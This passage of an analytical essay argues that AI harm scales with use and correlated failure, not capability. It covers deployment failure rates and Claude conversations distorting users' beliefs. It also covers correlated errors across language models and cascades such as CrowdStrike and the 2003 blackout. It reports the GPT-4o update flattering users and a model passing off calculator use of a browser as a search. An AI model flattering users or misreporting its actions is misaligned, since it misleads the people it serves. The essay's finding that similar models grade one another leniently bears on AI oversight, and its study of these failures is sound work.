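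Rates from real traffic are the right ones for estimating total failures. At GPT-5.4's rates, a billion turns would contain about 37,000 unsafe responses about self-harm, 321,000 that encourage unhealthy emotional reliance and 3.2 million with fabricated facts. Nobody measured how much harm these failures did, and many of the fabricated facts probably did none. The data also exclude business customers and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations.

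Newer models did not always fail less often. GPT-5 produced 11.4 hateful responses per 100,000 turns, while the three later models the team studied produced 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0. Changes in what people asked may explain part of this, but a developer can't assume the next model will have a lower $p$ for every kind of failure.

Williams and colleagues collected these rates to test a way of predicting them before release. They take real conversations with an older model, remove its last response, have the new model write a replacement and count the failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Overall, the forecasts for that model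 were no better than assuming the previous model's failure rates would continue, though they were better for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still produce 5,000 cases in a billion messages.

### A flaw that testers scored as a success

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

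Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time. Nobody has published a count of the people the update harmed. If one user in 100,000 had done something seriously damaging with the updated model's encouragement, that would have been 5,000 people. That rate is hypothetical, and the real one could be far lower or higher.

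Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the users liked it. OpenAI now thinks that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the problem.

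More testing of the same kind would not have helped. The $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound only on the rate of failures that testers recognise. Here people saw the flawed behaviour and approved of it, so testing with more of them would have made OpenAI more confident in a bad release.

GPT-4o was much more capable than a valve timer, and this contributed to the harm, because a cruder program could not have flattered anyone so convincingly. But the model only had to agree too readily with a very large number of people, which required no planning or search for a harmful outcome.

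### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure a related problem directly in *Who's in Charge?*. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs about reality, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the severity of the rest.

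Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in 0.076% of the Claude conversations they studied, about one in 1,300. In typical cases, Claude agreed that a user was the target of an elaborate conspiracy or had a divine mission. The researchers calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like these. The 100 million figure is illustrative, not Claude's actual traffic, and they expect rates to vary between chatbots.

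The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, where a user had adopted a false belief or regretted an action. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or otherwise distorted actions in 0.018%. At the same assumed traffic, those rates would mean about 48,000 and 18,000 such conversations a day. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and others had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it.

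Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people often don't come back to tell a chatbot what happened. But classifier errors could also have made the measured rates too high. If the rating model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Its ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which supports the general pattern but isn't precise enough to confirm a rate this low. Given the examples, though, the true rate is very unlikely to be zero.

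The failures are also more common where they can do the most damage. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, the largest category of use. Both this potential and signs of actual distortion were more common among users who seemed vulnerable. If failures also harm vulnerable people more, the covariance term in the total is positive, as with the benefit claims.

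Anthropic's newer study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, with rates of 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. The sycophantic conversations made up about half a percent of the full sample, which also included conversations that didn't ask for guidance. This rate is much higher than the rate of severe distortion, but sycophancy is a milder fault, such as agreeing that a partner is in the wrong after hearing one side. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems. On a deliberately difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, though other changes to the model may have contributed.

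### Three replies to the multiplication argument

Some people would probably have fared worse without these products. Someone in a crisis at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to, and a friend might have given worse advice. Anthropic found people who said they used AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. That doesn't do much to defend the GPT-4o update, because the alternative there was the version people had been using a week earlier, which OpenAI itself preferred. Anthropic also says it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead. Researchers could measure whether people fare better with these products by offering access to a random half of a group of volunteers and following everyone's health and relationships for some months, but none of the studies here did so.

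Scale also multiplies benefits. If an average use brings a benefit $b$, the net effect is $N(b - ps)$ instead of a loss of $Nps$. A product that does more good than harm per use does so at any scale, so a large number of failures does not by itself show that it should be withdrawn. But the capability-limit claim is about the size of the harm, which the benefit does not reduce. The people who benefit may also differ from those who are hurt. Measuring the balance would require tracking good and bad outcomes in the same population. User ratings are a poor substitute, because Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but below average where they had acted against their own values or judgment.

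The strongest reply is that a central provider can withdraw a flawed version everywhere. With a billion uses a day and a failure rate of one in a million, a flaw causes 5,000 failures if the provider removes it after five days and 365,000 if it takes a year. Providers could measure this protection by recording how long they took to notice and fix each flaw and how many uses occurred in the meantime. The GPT-4o episode is encouraging because a partial fix took three days and a full withdrawal took about five.

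However, that flaw was easy to notice and arrived in a single update. In feedback that Claude users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period. They could not tell how much of the rise came from new models, new users or a greater willingness to confide in Claude, so there was no single faulty version to withdraw. Even a fast withdrawal would not help someone who had already acted on the advice.

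## Identical copies that fail together

Suppose a thousand clinics each use a program to sort urgent cases from routine ones, and each clinic's program has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, ten clinics will have a failure each day, whether they run a thousand unrelated programs or a thousand copies of the same one.

Copying changes how the failures are spread over time. If the thousand clinics run unrelated programs, between 3 and 18 of them fail on about 99 days in 100, and the chance that they all fail on the same day is 1 in $10^{2000}$. If they all run one model and err together, there is a 99% chance each day that none of them fails and a 1% chance that they all do.

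Whether that is worse depends on what people can do when a clinic's program fails. Suppose the other clinics have enough spare staff to take on the patients of up to 100 failed clinics. With unrelated programs, this is practically always enough. With identical copies, the patients of at least 900 clinics have nowhere to go on a day when they all fail, which averages out at 9 clinics a day. Treating the severity $s$ in the formula $H = Nps$ as fixed leaves this out, because each failure does more harm when neighbouring clinics have failed too.

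Engineers call this kind of uniformity a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop variety so widely that a single disease can destroy the whole harvest. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list "monoculture collapse" among the main ways groups of AI agents can fail. They warn that a group can be unsafe even if each agent is safe by itself.

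If the claim is that a system's capability limits the harm from any single failure, a shared fault also makes it unclear what counts as a single failure. Someone could count the bad day as a thousand small failures, none of which did great harm, or as one very harmful failure of one model.

### Why more systems may not average out the errors

People often expect errors to cancel out across a large number of systems. How far they do depends on the correlation between them, written $\rho$, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together. Let each of $N$ systems make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, a measure of how widely they scatter, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between pairs. The variance of the sum of the errors is then $N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the average:

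$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, but the second doesn't depend on $N$. With $N = 1{,}000$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the variance is $0.0008 + 0.2 = 0.2008$. If the systems were independent, it would be 0.001, about 200 times smaller. A thousand systems with this fairly low correlation average out their errors no better than five independent ones would, and increasing the number to a million would barely reduce the variance.

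The same formula gives the spread for the clinics:

| Correlation between clinics | Average failures a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is roughly how far a typical day departs from the average. When the correlation is between 0 and 1, the likelihood of the worst day cannot be calculated from the standard deviation, because it depends on which failures the systems share.

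### A better system that gives worse results

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that sharing a system can do harm even without any sudden fault. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than the humans, but it gives both firms the same ranking, including the same mistakes. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

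Their main theorem covers ranking methods that meet two conditions, which appear in steps 1 and 4 below. For any level of human accuracy, there is then a higher level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, and yet the two firms would hire better people in total if both used humans. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. If the algorithm were only as accurate as the humans, the firm hiring second would prefer its own evaluator to the ranking its rival had just used. A fresh ranking might spot a good candidate whom the first one had misjudged.
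2. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, both firms would prefer it.
3. Somewhere in between is a level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well either way.
4. At that level, a firm that uses a human does better if its rival uses a human too, because a less accurate rival leaves better people behind. Two firms using humans therefore do better than two using the algorithm.
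5. If the algorithm is then made very slightly more accurate, both firms strictly prefer it, but together they still hire worse people than they would have with humans.

The harm can be small or absent. In one example with three candidates, the firms' total benefit was about 4% lower with the algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm's average benefit fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm makes no difference.

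Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose their sources of advice selfishly, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of the best achievable total. (The 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) This holds for any number of firms and sources, provided that no candidate has negative value and that each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. They call the result reassuring, and it does rule out the worst outcomes in ordinary hiring. But if sources can violate the second condition without limit, the loss can also grow without limit. The guarantee also covers only the expected total, so an arrangement that works well on most days and fails everywhere on a few could satisfy it.

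### How often language models make the same mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using models from different companies may not avoid a monoculture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between the models.

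Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have received no interview. When each firm used a different language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so not every shared rejection was necessarily an error.

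Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy. The adjustment matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Their score is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

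where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 therefore means no more agreement than chance. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models, the more alike their mistakes. They also had nine models mark answers written by others, and found that each gave higher marks to models resembling itself, even after allowing for accuracy. This weakens a common safeguard, which is to have one model check the work of another.

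Polling several models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. With independent errors, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right just 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time.

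All of these results come from tests with fixed answers, and the models may agree partly because some wrong answers are so tempting that a human class might choose them too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by comparing each pair of models with how often other models picked the same wrong answer to the same question. To predict which pairs would fail together, they measured how much smaller two models' answers to open-ended prompts became when a program compressed them together, since shared patterns save space. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the pairs with the most similar patterns had an average shared-failure score of 0.167, and those with the least similar had 0.086. Choosing unlike models would therefore help, but even the least similar pairs failed together more often than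 chance.

### Trading agents with the same false information

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied how shared behaviour affects a market. They split each trader's action into two parts. The corrective part pushes the price towards the asset's true value, and the non-corrective part is the rest, such as a reaction to recent price trends. Non-corrective actions need not be mistakes, but if they are correlated across traders, they don't cancel out. The variance formula above gives the minimum variance that remains however many traders join.

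To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between price and value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five responses per model in each scenario, removed the part that the price gap explained, and compared the remainder for all 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs were more correlated, whether capability was measured by a knowledge test or by users' ratings of chatbots. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. A single model had a variance of 0.021, and even an unlimited number of such models would reduce it only to 0.010, about half.

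These 21 pairs are not 21 separate pieces of evidence, because each of the seven models appears in six of them. An unusual model could therefore affect the result a good deal, and the reported statistical significance is probably too strong. (Tieman and Markou, who had the same difficulty with their pairs, resampled whole models to estimate their uncertainty.)

Ross and colleagues then ran simulated markets lasting 100 rounds, in which the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each market contained copies of one language model, mixed in varying proportions with traders who bought and sold at random. When the information was sound, the price followed the true value more closely as the models' share of the market grew, for all three models tested. Without the random traders, the average error was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. Similar behaviour helped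 here because the models were all pushing the price in the right direction.

In a second experiment, every trader received eight comments each round that claimed the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told them to trade on a lower figure. This time, the error grew with the models' share of the market. In markets made up entirely of language models, it was five to seven times as large as in markets of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, worse than chance. In a control condition with harmless, mixed comments, all three models always traded in the right direction.

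The experiment shows that the same traders can steady a market or distort it, depending on the information they share. It does not show that more capable models distort it more. It used only three models in one simplified market, with five runs per condition in the first experiment and three in the second. The traders in each market were also copies of a single model and all received the same false comments, so the results can't separate the effect of similar models from the effect of similar information. It would be useful to test whether the errors cancel out when each trader receives different false claims, some too high and some too low. Ross and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds outside their simulation, though they compare it with the 2010 Flash Crash, in which trading algorithms briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value.

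If correlation rises with capability, stronger systems could be more dangerous than weak ones in this way. But weak systems can also fail together, because copies of a simple program behave alike without any capability at all.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The failure was in ordinary software. Falcon reads small files of rules that describe suspicious behaviour, and CrowdStrike updates these often to protect customers against new methods of attack. According to the company's root-cause analysis, one type of rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch had done no damage for months because every earlier rule of that type accepted anything in the last field, but the new file contained a rule that checked it.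 Falcon looked for a 21st value, read past the end of its list and crashed. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed with it, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

CrowdStrike had checked the file before sending it out, but its checking program was also written as if Falcon would supply 21 values. Testing the file on one real computer would probably have revealed the fault, but testing thousands of earlier files would not have, because none of them used the last field.

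Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals, so the disruption was much greater than that percentage suggests. Parametrix, which analyses outages for insurers, used a model to estimate that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. The estimate leaves out smaller firms and most of the rest of the world. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million.

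CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but most computers that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Technicians often had to start each computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and on encrypted machines they first had to find a recovery key. CrowdStrike reported on 29 July, ten days after the failure, that about 99% of its Windows installations were running again.

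The outage is strong evidence against both the single-failure and total-harm readings, if billions of dollars in losses count as great harm. The program was comparing data with a list and could not plan or search for a way to cause damage. The harm was so large because millions of computers contained the same flaw and received the same file within an hour or so.

### When diversity is worth its cost

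Uniform systems have advantages. One repair can serve every copy, as with the GPT-4o update. CrowdStrike's customers all got the same instructions, whereas a thousand unrelated faults would each have needed a separate investigation. Simultaneous failures are also hard to miss. However, the CrowdStrike outage shows that a repair found quickly can still be slow to apply. The affected organisations all needed technicians at the same time, so they could not easily borrow help from one another.

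A shared system may also be better. In the hiring simulations by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random mix, because their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Among the language-model options, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, although the applicants who were hired were more likely to get a job they preferred.

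To weigh these advantages against the danger, suppose the thousand clinics replace their single program with ten unrelated ones, each serving 100 clinics and each twice as likely to fail. The average number of failures doubles, from 10 clinics a day to 20. But two programs seldom fail on the same day, so spare staff can usually cope, and the average number of clinics whose patients go unseen falls from 9 a day to about 1.7. The single program would have to be repaired more than five times as fast to do as well. Without spare staff, the ten programs would do twice as much harm as the single one.

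Diversity is therefore worthwhile when people can turn to a working system if theirs fails, or when they can recover from scattered failures but not simultaneous ones. It can also keep an attack that exploits one program, such as a worm, from spreading to every system. It helps much less where each failure does the same harm regardless of the others. For example, a patient who gets the wrong dose at one hospital is no better off because another hospital uses different software.

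The alternatives also have to fail on different cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when models trained on the same data will do so. Some errors come from chance events during training. Retraining with different random choices can help with these, because one model may get right what another got wrong. Other errors come from the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group. A random sample of 1,000 qualified applicants has about a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group, and every model trained on it may then reject such people. Training more models on the same sample won't fix that, but increasing the sample to 5,000 would cut the chance to less than 1%.

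Organisations can get some of the benefit of diversity more cheaply by updating identical systems at different times. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to one computer in a hundred and waited an hour, it might have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. The company later introduced staged releases for such files. During the delay, however, attackers may strike computers that are still waiting for an update. Staging also does not help with a flaw that goes unnoticed until a later event triggers it in every copy at once, as the false comments did with the simulated traders.

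## Simple faults in tightly connected systems

Identical copies can fail together because they share a flaw. Connected systems can fail together even without a shared flaw, because the failure of one can overload the next or give it false information. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

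That accident began with a routine fault that stopped the pumps feeding water to the plant's steam generators. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves on their pipes closed. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a lamp in the control room had gone out, but the lamp showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. As cooling water escaped, misleading readings led the operators to cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted.

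### Normal accident theory

Perrow explained such accidents by two properties of the plant as a whole. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. *Tight coupling* means that the connections between parts are so direct and fast that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. A system can have either property without the other, and Perrow gave examples of all four combinations:

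| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |

On an assembly line, a fault is easy to see and workers can stop the line while they fix it. A university has many unexpected problems, but when a timetable is muddled, for example, staff have plenty of time to improvise. A fault on a railway can spread quickly, but managers can predict most of the ways this might happen and drill their staff in set responses.

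A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow argued that they require opposite things of its operators. Operators need the freedom to investigate and try things because faults combine unpredictably, but they also need to follow central instructions at once because faults spread fast. Perrow thought that no organisation could fully meet both needs. Adding safety devices would not solve the problem either, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

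Critics have found the theory hard to test. Andrew Hopkins, who studies industrial disasters, objected in 1999 that it applies to very few accidents and that Perrow never defined his two properties precisely. An analyst who already knows that a plant has had a bad accident may classify the plant as complex and tightly coupled for that reason.

The claim that a system's capability limits the harm it can cause is doubtful even if Perrow was wrong to think such accidents unavoidable. In a tightly coupled system, the harm from a fault depends on where it occurs and what relies on the faulty part, and a great deal can rely on a part as simple as a lamp or a valve. *Why localized failures go global* (2026), from the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, makes the same point about an outage in April 2026 that cut off Microsoft 365 users in every major region for a little over an hour.

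### How far one fault spreads

The simplest model of a cascade supposes that each fault causes $R$ further faults on average. One initial fault then causes $R$ more, those cause $R^2$ between them, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the expected total, including the initial fault, is

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

This gives 2 faults at $R = 0.5$, 10 at $R = 0.9$ and 100 at $R = 0.99$. If $R$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade may continue until no parts are left to fail.

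The formula has no term for the faulty part's capability. $R$ depends on how many other parts rely on each part, how much spare capacity the parts have and how quickly people can separate them. Capability might still affect the harm, for example if a more capable part fails less often or finds new ways to spread a fault. But lowering $R$ from 0.99 to 0.9 prevents as much harm as making the initial faults ten times rarer.

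Cascades also vary widely in size around their average. Suppose the number of further faults each fault causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent chance events. At $R = 0.99$, about 37% of initial faults then cause nothing further, and about three-quarters of cascades stop at ten faults or fewer. The remaining quarter average about 400 faults. Engineers who had seen several faults stop early could easily believe that their system contained faults well, even when it was close to no longer doing so.

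The model treats $R$ as fixed, which is often wrong. When parts share a load, each failure puts more load on the others, so $R$ rises as the cascade grows.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US trading firm that handled orders for other brokers. A 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, explains how a forgotten piece of software nearly destroyed it:

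1. Knight's routing program split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for turning on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked.
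4. On 1 August, customers' orders arrived with the switch on. Seven servers ran the new code. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because nothing told it to stop.
5. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, its computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any system that could block orders.

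Power Peg was a loop with a broken stopping rule. It could lose so much because Knight had given it direct access to the market without a working limit. The case shows that very simple automation can bring down a large company. It is weaker evidence of great harm to society, because much of the money Knight lost went to the traders on the other side of the deals.

### The Flash Crash

The September 2010 joint report on the Flash Crash by the SEC and the futures regulator also begins with a simple selling program. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

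That rule assumed that high volume meant plenty of buyers. But high-speed traders bought the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth, which pushed up the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, they accounted for about half of all trading but added only about 200 contracts to their holdings. The program finished in about 20 minutes, although an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours. As other buyers withdrew, the fall spread from futures to individual shares, some of which sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

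How much blame the program deserves is disputed. The exchange that hosted the futures said the sale was a small part of that day's volume, and a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market. The lasting harm was much smaller than the nearly $1 trillion that briefly disappeared, because most prices recovered within minutes and the exchanges cancelled trades at the most absurd prices. The episode still shows how a rule that works in a calm market can speed up a collapse once other automated traders react to it.

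### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a fault in alarm software helped cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The final report of the US-Canadian task force (2004) traces the events to the control room of FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio.

At 2:14 p.m., the program that warned FirstEnergy's operators of trouble on the grid stopped working without any sign of failure. Engineers at General Electric, which supplied the software, later found that two processes had tried to change the same data at once and left the program stuck. Just after 3 p.m., a high-voltage line sagged into a tree that FirstEnergy had not trimmed, and shut down. Its power moved to other lines, and two more failed in the same way by 3:41. With no alarms, the operators thought their grid was working normally, and they discounted phone calls from outsiders who could see that it was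 not.

At 4:06, an overloaded line disconnected automatically, and the collapse became too fast for anyone to stop. Within about seven minutes, more than 500 generating units had shut down across eight US states and Ontario. The task force estimated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line disconnected. That was about a fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost.

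The alarm program controlled no power line, but it had a great deal of influence because people relied on it and took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. On a quieter day, its failure might have done no harm. Anderson Economic Group, a US consulting firm, puts the blackout's direct losses at nearly $10.7 billion in today's money, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated in 2012 that the blackout also caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. This makes it a stronger case than Knight's against the single-failure reading, although the task force also blamed the trees, the operators' poor training and weak oversight by the regional coordinator.

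### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365, which provides email, meetings and documents to offices around the world, began to fail. It was one of several large outages within a week. According to an account by Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026), the fault was in the gateway servers that pass users' traffic to the services behind them. An update in July had introduced a defect that could make a server freeze under certain heavy loads. The defect did no harm for three months, and Microsoft's tests missed it because they mostly used older machines with fewer processor cores, where it was milder. CrowdStrike's tests had similarly missed its faulty file because they did not reproduce the conditions that triggered the failure.

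Two ordinary events then combined with the defect. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic for Teams, Microsoft's meeting program, moved from a separate gateway to the affected one. Nearly 14% of the affected gateway's servers were also out of service for an unrelated reason. When US traffic reached its daily peak, servers began to freeze, and the system sent their users to servers that still worked. Rerouting normally protects users from a local fault, but here it overloaded the healthy servers too.

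The process sped up because the remaining servers had to take on the work of those that failed. If traffic stays constant and spreads evenly, losing 14% of the servers gives each of the others about 16% more work. If half of the remaining servers then freeze, the rest have 2.3 times their normal load. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers in North America had stopped responding, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate fault had disabled them.

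Recovery was slow because restarted servers froze again as soon as they met the waiting traffic. Engineers had to disconnect them in batches, restart them, install a fix and restart them again. The email service was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages, but British hospitals cancelled some operations and the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals.

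Anderson Economic Group estimated the losses at roughly $7 billion. The outage affected about 420 million people, so the average loss was only about $17 per person. For most of them it was a nuisance, so the case is stronger evidence against the total-harm reading than against a reading that counts only deaths or ruin as "great harm".

### The US flight stoppage

On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped takeoffs across the United States for about four hours. Its head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a preliminary explanation on 1 December, quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the FAA's telecommunications network, had failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, unaware that the fibre-optic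 line he was connecting had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, and a flood of messages travelled over a backup copper line into the rest of the network.

MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the messages arrived at about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. Older equipment could not handle the load, and radio and radar signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Engineers had installed the same type of router at least 68 times without trouble, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026).

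The parties disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says it has asked the manufacturer to change the software. The manufacturer says it has received no such request and that the device worked as the installer had configured it. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told the Senate on 2 December that the router was sound and that the contractor had set it up wrongly. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that he asked his department's inspector general to investigate both the contractor and the FAA's oversight of it. In each explanation, a simple device repeated messages that other equipment could not handle.

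Counts of cancelled flights vary widely, mainly because they cover different days and different operators:

- For 13 November alone, the tracking site FlightAware counted 9,132 cancellations, as Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* notes. The FAA counted 12,462, of which 9,082 were by major airlines, so most of the gap probably comes from smaller operators.
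- The total over three days was more than 18,000, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*, and the disruption affected over 1.5 million passengers.
- Anderson Economic Group counted about 20,000 over four days.

Some of these flights would have been cancelled anyway. Anderson Economic Group tried to allow for this by counting only delays and cancellations above the usual level. It estimated passengers' losses at more than $1.9 billion, mostly from lost time, hotels, meals and abandoned trips (Mathews, 2026, *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion*). The estimate leaves out the airlines' losses.

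Unlike the losses from Microsoft's outage, these came from a decision to stop flights. Officials knew that the network was overloaded and that people could die if it failed, but they did not yet know what was wrong, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). They accepted a large and certain loss to avoid a possible disaster. The $1.9 billion is therefore a poor measure of the harm the fault could have done in the air.

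### Bank and NSA outages, and the question of AI

Banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages in the following days. JPMorgan Chase said an internal software bug had delayed payments involving other banks. The NSA said service on its classified internal network had worsened during scheduled maintenance. Because so many failures happened so close together, many people suspected an attack or out-of-control AI agents.

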